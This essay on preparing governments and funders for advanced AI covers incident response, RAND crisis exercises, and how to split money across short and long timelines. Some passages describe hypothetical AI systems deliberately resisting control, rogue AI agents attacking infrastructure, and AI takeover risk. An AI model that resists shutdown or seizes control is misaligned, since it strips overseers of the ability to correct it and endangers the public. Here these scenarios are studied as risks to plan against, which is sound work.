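| Reserve funds | One budget cycle | Whatever else the money could have done | Politicians spend them on something else |
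| Incident response | 1 to 2 years, with exercises | Staff and backup systems | Contacts change and equipment expires |
| Means to stop development | Seconds inside one company, years between countries | Delayed benefits from AI | Developers move elsewhere or learn to need fewer chips |

Winter and Bullock put information near the top of their list, and it takes little effort to collect. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to email the US Commerce Department once every few months. Officials abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

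Laws are harder to revoke but take longer to pass. California legislators introduced their first major bill on frontier AI in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The vetoed bill also shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system, which was among the best available. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because amending a law can take many months.

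Whistleblowers can tell a government what companies leave out of their reports. SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, so other employees who discover a danger may have to rely on more general laws. Those laws mostly protect people who report a violation, and a company could release a very dangerous model without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock support a US Senate bill that would also protect people who report a substantial and specific danger. They accept that it could bring some frivolous lawsuits and that broad protections can make it easier to take trade secrets.

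They consider hiring the most important part, but governments struggle with it because private employers can pay many times more. They would like agencies to employ more experts than today's rules require, and suggest a reserve corps of private specialists whom the US government could call up in an emergency. A reserve corps costs less than permanent staff, but many of its members would probably work for the companies under investigation, which would need them at the same time.

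The UK AI Security Institute gives the clearest public figures for a testing body. In April 2023, ministers announced the taskforce that became the institute, and in November 2024 it published its first detailed results from testing a model before release. DSIT, the British science and technology department that runs it, allocated £66 million for 2025–26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy 16% less than the 2025–26 budget.

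The British institute's £240 million over four years is 12% of what Britain set aside for its AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It is also less than half of what DSIT will spend on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards. Winter and Bullock estimate that the British institute gets roughly ten times as much as its US counterpart, which implies a US budget of about £6 million a year. Another £6 million a year would about double the US budget but raise the British one by about a tenth.

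### Powers, plans and money

Legal powers cost little to hold. Legislators can pass a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs, or require companies to reduce a risk and let them decide how. But legal power over an AI model is of little use if someone else already has a copy. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to write security standards for AI developers and make compliance a condition of public contracts.

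Officials also have to know in advance which powers they have. Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that responders clearly have the authority to cut the power to a burning building. But if they suspect that a data center is running an AI agent that is disrupting the local water supply, cutting its power could mean negotiating with many parties while the damage spreads. Before an emergency, a lawyer could probably take a few weeks and very little money to determine what authority responders would have.

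Emergency funding can take longer to secure than legal authority. When the Zika virus spread through the Americas in 2016, the US Public Health Emergency Fund held about $57,000. President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September. In those seven months, an AI capability that doubles every two months would grow about elevenfold.

### Incident response and the means to stop

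Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers what to do when an AI system is already outside anyone's control. If the cause is an accident, such as trading or logistics agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. If a system is deliberately resisting, he recommends increasingly severe steps, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks or even the power supply. Responders then have to remove the system completely before they restore service, or it may start again.

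The emergency measures could themselves do enormous harm, since people depend on electricity for food, medicine and life support. Gruetzemacher argues that backup supplies would make leaders more willing to act. Suppose an incident would cause 1,000 units of damage if it continued, and a shutdown that reliably ends it would cause 100. A leader who wants to minimize expected damage should order the shutdown once the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10%. If backup systems reduce the harm from the shutdown to 20 units, the threshold falls to 2%, so she may be able to act days earlier.

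He says governments could install circuit breakers now without losing much political support, but the engineering may be harder than that suggests. Jackson points out that many companies share each data center, and its operator has trouble telling one customer's misbehaving AI from everything else running there. Until operators can do this, stopping one AI may require shutting down the whole data center.

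Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues for being able to slow AI development before anything goes wrong. A company that is ahead can slow down alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts. He is more hopeful about national regulation, because governments already make airlines and nuclear plants prove that they are safe. Restraint between countries is the hardest kind to arrange, but it has an important advantage because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain.

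Carlsmith wants to "build the brakes" before deciding how much to slow AI development. He worries that a system for restraining AI worldwide could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. A pause could also let unused progress build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. These risks depend heavily on the design, so even people who doubt they would ever support a slowdown may have reason to fund work on how inspectors could verify one.

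### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has been using its "Day After AGI" exercises to ask officials what they would most lack in an AI crisis. Usually, ten to 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, with no preparation. They hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend, and then learn of an unexpected development, which usually makes the situation worse. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

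Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. The table draws on four reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race with China, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in which officials played cabinet members.

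| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What players found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles | A fast way to identify the attacker, targeted shutdowns, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI in a year, then a US company claims to have done it | A way to check technical claims, a framework for working with AI companies |
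| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Germany, Netherlands, France | 3 | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, independent testing of models |

In Robot Insurgency, players first had to respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks worldwide. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating compromised data centers and protecting military communications. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. It would cost almost nothing, but nobody could set it up in the week between the two halves of the game.

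The European officials had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. They also spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis at all. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as one would be one of the cheapest improvements any government could make.

These results are better evidence of what players want than of what would work. RAND chose the crises, and players could wish for a capability without giving anything up for it. The groups also varied a lot. Smith and colleagues counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, and one of the four groups had a single official among its 12 players. The researchers plan to give later groups some of the missing capabilities and see whether they help, which would be a much better test.

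A more persuasive finding is that players facing different crises in the United States and Europe all wanted a way to check what AI companies told them. Two Moonshots also gives some support to forecasting, because its players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

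### Resilience as a hedge

Several RAND researchers argued in 2026 that countries should stop staking so much on one path to advanced AI. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, so he would judge a country's strategy by how much its benefits exceed the damage.

Suppose one country starts using advanced AI two years before its rival. It gains 100 units of benefit a year but loses 40 to accidents. The rival gains the same amount but loses only 20, because its companies limit what AI agents may do and its utilities can still run by hand. The rival's total net gain catches up eight years after the first country began. This result doesn't hold if the leader can use those first two years to keep everyone else from catching up, or if one of the accidents is so bad that nobody recovers.

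Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to national security. They worry that a country may take desperate risks if it expects the winner of the AI race to dominate forever. They propose protecting the US AI industry from disruption and preparing defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

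Some of the work falls outside government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that employers, unions and charities both plan for workers who have to change jobs and help communities prepare for AI-related shocks. Much of this would also be useful in an ordinary recession, so it loses less of its value if transformative AI comes late.

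### Whether preparedness works

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both later lost far more people per head to COVID-19 than New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

Several studies in 2020 found that the index did not predict which countries would do well, and in some comparisons the countries with higher scores had more deaths. Those comparisons were crude, because richer countries tend to have older populations and to record more of their COVID-19 deaths. A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries, adjusted for factors such as age and national income, and still found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected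 people who died.

Higher trust did correlate with fewer infections. The researchers estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted their governments as much as Danes do, and about 40% fewer if they had trusted other people as much as Danes do. These estimates rest on correlations, so raising trust might not have had that effect.

Ledesma and colleagues reported a more favorable result in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths from undiagnosed COVID-19, and adjusted for population age and income. The link disappeared when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

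The early results suggest that a government with plans and laboratories won't necessarily use them well. These resources may still be useful, though, because the reanalysis suggests that bad data could have hidden a real benefit. A fair reading is that preparedness probably helped somewhat, but too little to show up reliably in comparisons between countries.

Part of the problem may be that an index adds up capacities that depend on one another. Suppose a response has five steps, from noticing the threat to getting the public to cooperate, and fails if any step fails. A country with a 95% chance of success at four steps and 5% at the fifth averages 77%, but its chance of completing all five is only 4%. A country with a 60% chance at every step has a lower average but an 8% chance of completing all five. The United States had this kind of weakness in 2019, when it led the index overall but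 got the lowest possible score for public confidence in government.

Researchers have begun to design similar measures for AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents. These measures would help a funder most if they identified the weakest step. In the example, raising that step from 5% to 10% doubles the country's chance of success, while perfecting the other four barely changes it.

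Exercises can also lead to little change. In 2016 British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, officials had not carried out many of the recommendations. Governments could easily neglect RAND's lists of missing capabilities in the same way unless someone has the job of checking, a year later, what they have built.

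### Who pays, and what can go wrong

Preparations for an emergency look wasteful until one happens. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million protective masks. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2020 that the state stopped maintaining them in 2011 to save at most $5.8 million a year, then had to search for the same equipment when COVID-19 arrived. Jackson's manual backups for water and power systems would face similar pressure to cut spending, because utilities adopt AI largely to avoid paying for the old way of working.

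Governments can also misuse the powers they hold in reserve. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Winter and Bullock believe the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation, but they note that a government might need this kind of power in a real emergency.

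This is a reason to start with testing, reporting and expert staff, which make a government less likely to use its stronger powers on the basis of bad information. Winter and Bullock also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though someone would first have to develop reliable tests of whether a system would refuse such orders.

Officials can also promise flexibility without preparing anything. A funder can check for this by asking who would act, under which law, with what money, and when those people last practiced.

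The hardest problem may be that the benefits are spread widely. Suppose a company exchanges data with ten others, and each of the 11 has a 5% chance of starting an AI accident that reaches all of them. The company's total risk is about 43%. If it makes its own systems perfectly safe, the risk falls only to about 40%, so it may decide not to. If all 11 made their systems perfectly safe, the risk would disappear. Jackson describes the same weakest-link problem in the years after the September 11 attacks, when scholars expected companies to hold back on security because their neighbors might not invest. He suggests that companies work together or that governments take the lead.

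Charitable funders can fill some of the gap because they don't need to capture the benefits themselves. Gifts from Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, among others, helped pay for the Robot Insurgency exercises. Both have also funded forecasting, so they face the choice between forecasting and adaptive capacity.

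## Spreading work across short and long timelines

A funder who decides to pay for preparation still has to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Engineers might have a shutdown procedure for data centers ready within a year, while a new research field can take ten years to build. Dividing her money only by how likely each date is would ignore that a dollar may do more good on one timeline than on another.

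*Leverage* is how much a unit of effort achieves if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Someone comparing two timelines should multiply the probability of each by its leverage. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued on similar grounds that the AI safety field might be devoting too little to scenarios where AI comes soon. He thought these scenarios were relatively unlikely, but that nobody would have time to address them later.

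### Dividing $100 million

If returns never diminished, she should spend everything on the timeline with the higher product. In practice funders take the best projects first, so later dollars do less. For a problem of unknown difficulty, according to Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources, which means that each doubling of spending adds about the same amount. If that holds for both timelines, the best share of the budget for timeline i is

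Shareᵢ = pᵢ · Lᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ · Lⱼ

where p is a timeline's probability and L its leverage, compared at equal levels of spending.

Suppose the field has $100 million and gives "soon" a 40% chance. If work for "soon" has twice the leverage of work for later timelines, multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "soon" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for later, so "soon" should get 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, of the money.

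| Leverage | Work for "soon" | Work for "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $40 million | $60 million |
| Twice as high for "soon" | $57 million | $43 million |
| Twice as high for "late" | $25 million | $75 million |

Small mistakes in the split do little harm. If the field divides its money according to the raw probabilities when work for "soon" has twice the leverage, the loss is equivalent to wasting about $6 million. Putting $90 million into "soon" instead would be like wasting $30 million.

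The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for the charity evaluator GiveWell. With the GiveWell curve, "soon" would get $68 million instead of $57 million.

An individual funder should look at what the field already spends. If it has spent $80 million on "soon" and $20 million on "late", her next dollar does three times as much good on "late", even though "soon" deserves more of the total. She also has to leave neglect out of her estimate of leverage, because the formula already accounts for what others have spent and she would be counting it twice.

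Money that arrives later can change how the field should divide its current budget. Suppose the field will raise another $100 million that it can use only if AI comes late. If that money will be as useful as money today, the field should spend all of its current budget on "soon". But later money can't make up for the years that a research field needs to mature. If it will do only as much good as $20 million would today, the best split of the current budget is $69 million for "soon" and $31 million for "late". The case for doing long-timeline work now therefore depends heavily on projects that can't be postponed.

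### Ord's case for long projects

In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord lists such projects, including founding organizations and research fields, building movements, finishing a PhD, and rising through a government department. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them.

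Ord thinks society at large hedges far too little against transformative AI arriving early. He worries that a minister who hears that experts don't know when it will arrive will pick the date that suits her. He compares her to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

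He has the opposite worry about the AI safety community. It already puts extra weight on short timelines, which he considers sensible, but he suspects that some people are betting on short timelines rather than hedging against them. They may be neglecting projects that need five years or more.

His own example is writing another book. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he assumed there was no time for one. He now estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to find a publisher, write it, publish it and let people read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value.

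That figure is probably somewhat generous, because a book doesn't deliver all its benefits the moment it succeeds. If its benefits arrive evenly over the ten years after those first five, and the yearly chance of transformative AI stays constant, the book keeps about 65% of its value. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, which would still be a small loss if it could otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, but few people have such an option. He guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

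The discount also does not account for leverage. Ord acknowledges that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

Planning for AI to arrive late also means planning for a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, US export controls may have given China 13 years of incentive to build its own chip industry, and mass unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. He therefore advises people to tailor their plans less to today's politicians and companies, and to avoid making claims now that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

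Nobody has measured how the community divides its effort, and Ord admits that he can't see the whole portfolio. One reader argued that he had it backward. Outside alignment, the reader said, researchers write almost nothing about how anyone could solve their problems in time if AI comes soon, and few people work on buying more time. An inexpensive survey of what funders and organizations are working on, and when they expect it to produce results, could settle much of this.

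### Greenblatt's reply

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He accepts that the distribution of timelines is broad, but he thinks short ones have more leverage because they are neglected and riskier, and because people can aim their work better at a world that still resembles today's. He also expects people to think more clearly about events that are close. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that safety researchers have spent too much time on optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones.

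He also gives higher probabilities than Ord, with a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it does so within five. Under the logarithmic formula, a timeline with a 50% chance should get most of the money if its leverage is slightly above average. At Ord's one in five, short timelines would need more than four times the leverage of long ones to get most of the money. The two men could therefore agree about leverage and still give opposite advice. Some of the gap between their probabilities comes from definitions, since AI could automate AI research some time before it meets Ord's standard for transformative AI.

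Greenblatt's most important claim may be that work aimed at short timelines carries over well to long ones, and that work aimed at long timelines carries over less well to short ones. Suppose 30 cents of every dollar spent on "soon" also counts as work for "late", and nothing carries over the other way. In the $100 million example, the best amount for "soon" then rises from $57 million to $82 million. If more than 43 cents of each dollar carries over, the best amount for work aimed only at "late" is zero.

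The claim is plausible for a testing method or a trained researcher, but less so for the projects on Ord's list, because two years of emergency work on current models won't establish a research field. Short-timeline work can even do harm if AI comes late. Another reader objected that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify racing to the frontier. Greenblatt thinks the harm is usually small, but he gives no examples.

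He is most sympathetic to the objection that longer timelines may offer more leverage if much of the work should aim to make the future better in other ways, rather than only to prevent AI from taking over. He leans against this but is very unsure.

### Forethought's estimates

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined that possibility for Forethought. They separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

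Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

The value of preventing a takeover and the value of improving the future both depend on things the worker doesn't control. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator would have ended up running the world anyway. Improving the future by 10 units is worth 5 in expectation if humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover, and 8 if it has an 80% chance.

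MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without a takeover if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They calculated this value by multiplying the chances of avoiding various failures, and gave a future that avoids them all a value of 1.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
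| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or reconcile them | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.07 / 0.04 |

(Forethought gives Taylor's last value as 0.14, but her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16.)

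Both think the future would be most valuable if advanced AI arrived in 2035. They expect very early arrival to make the transition faster and more chaotic, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They expect late arrival to give China more influence, and they consider extreme concentration of power much more likely if China is dominant than if the United States is.

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for work on 2027 to be the better choice. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

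Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that standard. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to train people or start organizations. The effective altruism movement's money and staff have grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, they would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. If the transition is slower, funders might also be able to pay for research by large numbers of human-level AI systems that people could still control.

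Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work toward the shorter end and funding toward the longer end. It concludes more tentatively that work on improving the future in other ways has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover. This second conclusion is less certain because the community may have less influence over AI projects by then, especially if governments or Chinese companies run them.

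The numbers are very rough. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of them as guesses they can't explain, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the most valuable future in 2027. Their estimates of its value differ by a factor of four or five, mostly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about whether people with good values will have power. Their agreement on 2035 isn't independent evidence, since they used the same model and shared many assumptions about China. Separating the two products is more useful than the dates, because a funder can use the separation to ask whether her project would still matter if other people failed at theirs.

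### Leicht's case for betting on one prediction

In *Powerless Predictions*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects to hedging by policy organizations. He argues that opportunities in AI policy are brief and appear around specific events, such as the first serious misuse of a model or the first visible wave of layoffs. At other times, commercial and geopolitical pressure usually defeats even clever advocates. He thinks an organization has to be in position before such an event, and the right position depends on which event comes first.

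An organization that expects layoffs should spend years working with unions and with politicians who care about jobs, while one that expects catastrophic misuse needs credibility with national security officials. A group that does a little of each will have the right policy paper when it is needed, but politicians will turn to people who have visibly cared about the issue for years. On this view, each organization should choose one prediction and build its alliances, hiring and public image around it. The field would stay robust because different organizations would bet on different predictions.

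The $100 million example favors spreading money on the usual assumption that each extra dollar does less, whereas Leicht thinks preparation achieves almost nothing until it makes an organization credible. Both can be right, because an organization may need a lot of preparation to become credible on one issue, while the tenth credible organization on that issue adds little.

Past crises support preparing early more than betting on one prediction. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, reports that after the 2008 financial collapse, Congress built its bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. After hackers broke into US agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, Congress drew on more than 80 recommendations that a cybersecurity commission had published nine months before the attack became public. The commission specialized in cybersecurity,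 but its recommendations covered many possible events. Congress didn't pass the resulting law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, so groups that start work after a crisis can sometimes still influence the response. In both cases, the winning proposals came from inside government, where an advocacy group may struggle to get a hearing even if it prepares for the right crisis.

Leicht also blames failed safety campaigns in 2023 and 2024 on advocates who ignored predictions. He says they should have foreseen that AI's commercial value would turn governments against regulation, and that close ties to one US party would provoke the other. This is easy to say in hindsight, and to show that a bet would have worked, he would need to identify an organization that predicted those changes in time and did better because of it.

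*You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* proposes a middle course between betting on one scenario and hedging across all of them. Each AI organization would write detailed instructions for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update them twice a year. Its staff would then know whom to call and what to propose in the first days of a crisis. According to the memo, the guesses will probably be wrong, but similar plans reportedly helped some people respond to a smaller incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

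Governments are less free to specialize because they have to respond to whatever happens. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary process for reviewing AI models, banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model less than two weeks later, and lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) therefore recommends that the administration prepare for several shocks at once, including biological weapons, dangerous open models and a shortage of chips. Leicht's advice to gamble is for advocates who can risk being wrong as long as somebody else is right.

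### Who keeps the bets different

Suppose five organizations are preparing for a policy window that exactly one of five equally likely crises will open. If at least one organization has specialized in that crisis, the result is worth 10. Additional specialists in it add nothing, and neither do specialists in the other crises. An organization that hedges across all five achieves a result worth 1 whichever crisis occurs.

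| How the five organizations prepare | Average result |
|---|---|
| Each specializes in a different crisis | 10 |
| Each picks one crisis at random | 6.7 |
| Each hedges across all five | 5 |
| All specialize in the same crisis | 2 |

Specialization does best when someone coordinates it and fairly well when people choose independently. If everyone makes the same choice, it does worse than the hedging Leicht criticizes. His advice also depends on hedged organizations being ineffective. If each achieved 2 instead of 1, five of them would do as well as five perfectly coordinated specialists.

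In 2025 Leicht hoped that funding, public attention and private initiative would keep the bets diverse without a coordinator. About a year later he found that this hadn't happened. In *The Flood*, he describes the safety movement in Washington as a handful of advocacy groups, the most visible of which have all made the same bet. They are waiting for public concern to produce a better federal law, and have allied with unions, child safety groups and populists who oppose any limits on state AI laws.

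Leicht thinks this lost them a chance to negotiate over the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The bill would have applied the strongest state rules on frontier AI nationwide, but it would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that it might have displaced some child safety laws without an adequate replacement. One leading safety group ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the bill, which he admits may bias him, and he expected it to fail anyway. He is more concerned that politicians who want to try a different approach to AI safety will now stay quiet.

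Funding strengthens the pattern because donors look for organizations with a track record, and their donations then extend that record. Anthropic (2026) brought its support for Public First Action to $40 million in July, all of it for public education and policy work rather than elections. People in the field also learn from one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, partly because those who expect AGI within two years don't want to wait for academic journals. Five organizations whose staff read the same forecasts and attend the same workshops are unlikely to each choose a different crisis.

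That leaves funders to coordinate. Leicht wants established foundations to find founders and pay for early polling. He also wants employees of AI companies who expect to become rich to announce what they would support. He accepts that experienced political operatives won't take tactical orders from donors, so a funder can choose which bets to fund but not the tactics. A funder with strong views will also find it hard to pay for bets she thinks are wrong. She could start by listing the most likely crises and checking whether any organization would be credible in each.

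Leicht's strongest evidence for spreading the money is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where two political networks, one for AI safety and one for the industry, spent heavily. The safety side's candidate, Alex Bores, lost to the early favorite despite about $19 million in support. Leicht concludes that money works well until a politician takes up the issue, and much less well after that. One race isn't enough to establish this, but the result fits the argument for funding a new organization instead of adding to an old one.

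### When a bet fails

Leicht admits that an organization whose prediction fails will become nearly obsolete. In the example with five crises, this happens to four of the five organizations even when the plan works. Their staff will still know how Congress works, but their alliances may be useless or even a burden. He says the coalition against limits on state laws is hard to redirect because its members agree on little else.

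Few directors will accept those odds unless funders protect them. A foundation could promise to support good staff for a year after a failed bet, and to judge each organization by how well it prepared, regardless of whether the crisis it planned for arrived. Without such promises, directors have good reason to hedge quietly or copy the most popular bet, since they are unlikely to be fired for a mistake that everyone else made too.

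It can also be hard to tell when a bet has failed. Leading the Future, the industry's network in the New York race, copied a strategy that had worked for cryptocurrency companies. The Argument, a magazine, said the plan had collapsed in less than a year because voters care much more about AI than about crypto. Yet Bores, the candidate Leading the Future wanted to defeat, lost. An organization that bets on layoffs could likewise insist for years that layoffs are about to start. It should write down at the start what it expects to see and by when, and let its funder hold it to that date.

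## When forecasts still matter

Planners can't avoid forecasting altogether. An organization that bets on layoffs and writes down when it expects them has made a forecast, and so has a funder who puts 57% of her money into short timelines. Six tests help planners work out when a better forecast would be a good use of the next dollar.

### Six tests for a forecast

A better forecast can change a decision if the organization's beliefs are near the point where its best plan changes. Suppose a foundation is considering a project that takes 20 years and achieves nothing if AGI comes first. The project keeps a tenth of its value if the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90%, and six tenths if the chance is 40%. If the foundation would fund the project as long as it kept at least a third of its value, and currently puts the chance of AGI at 70%, a small downward revision could lead it to fund the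 project. By contrast, no timeline study should change a legislature's vote on whether to make companies report serious AI incidents, because the reports cost little and are useful whether AGI is five years away or 25.

For a forecast to matter, the response should also take longer to build than the warning period lasts. Countries may need years to set up inspections that verify each other's restraint, but AI could go from worrying to dangerous within a year, so someone has to look further ahead than the visible signs allow. By contrast, OpenAI can halt a job within seconds, so it can wait until its monitors detect a problem.

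Forecasts are worth more when the commitment is large and hard to undo. A government about to spend $2 billion on a computing cluster can't get its money back if it buys the wrong chips at the wrong time. If a forecast has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake that would waste a quarter of the price, it is worth $50 million. Under the same assumptions, a forecast for a $200,000 fellowship program is worth $5,000. The charity running the program can also change it the next year.

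Forecasts also matter when keeping an option open is expensive. A water utility that lets AI run its pumps can keep enough trained staff to run them by hand. If this costs $5 million a year, a reliable forecast that AI failures will stay rare for five years could save the utility $25 million. A drafted emergency bill, however, costs almost nothing to keep on file, so nobody needs a forecast to decide whether to keep it.

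None of this helps unless forecasters have some skill at the horizon in question. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's task lengths at about 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. The faster trend produces tasks only 1.4 times as long as the slower one after six months, but 28 times as long after five years. Evaluators choosing which tests to write for next spring can work with the six-month range, but the five-year range is too wide for a ministry that wants to know what AI will do by then.

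Finally, someone has to be able and willing to act on the forecast. Open Philanthropy met this condition when it used its own budget to seek better benchmarks. An AI developer would not meet it if its managers would release the next model on schedule regardless of the forecast.

The tests aren't equally important. A forecast is worthless to a decision-maker, however large the commitment, if it can't change the plan, if forecasters have no skill, or if nobody will act on it. The size of the commitment and the resources needed to stay flexible affect how much she should invest in a forecast. Lead time affects whether she needs one at all or can just watch what happens.

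### Buying a forecast and a way to use it

In the example with Sprint, Build and Flexible, the Flexible option halved the value of a forecaster who is right 70% of the time. A right to change plans can instead increase the forecaster's value. In another version of the example, Flexible is unavailable and the organization has to start on Sprint or Build before the forecaster reports. It can buy the right to switch afterward for 0.5, perhaps by signing shorter leases and training its staff in both kinds of work. It can also switch early enough to get the new plan's full payoff, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

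| | No forecast | Forecast that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No right to switch | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| Right to switch, at a cost of 0.5 | 7.10 | 8.18 |

If the organization can switch but has no forecast, it starts on Build, learns nothing that would make it switch, and wastes 0.5. If it has a forecast but no right to switch, the forecast arrives too late to use. Having both gains it 0.58 over having neither. The right to switch is worth acquiring only if the forecaster is correct more than about 63% of the time.

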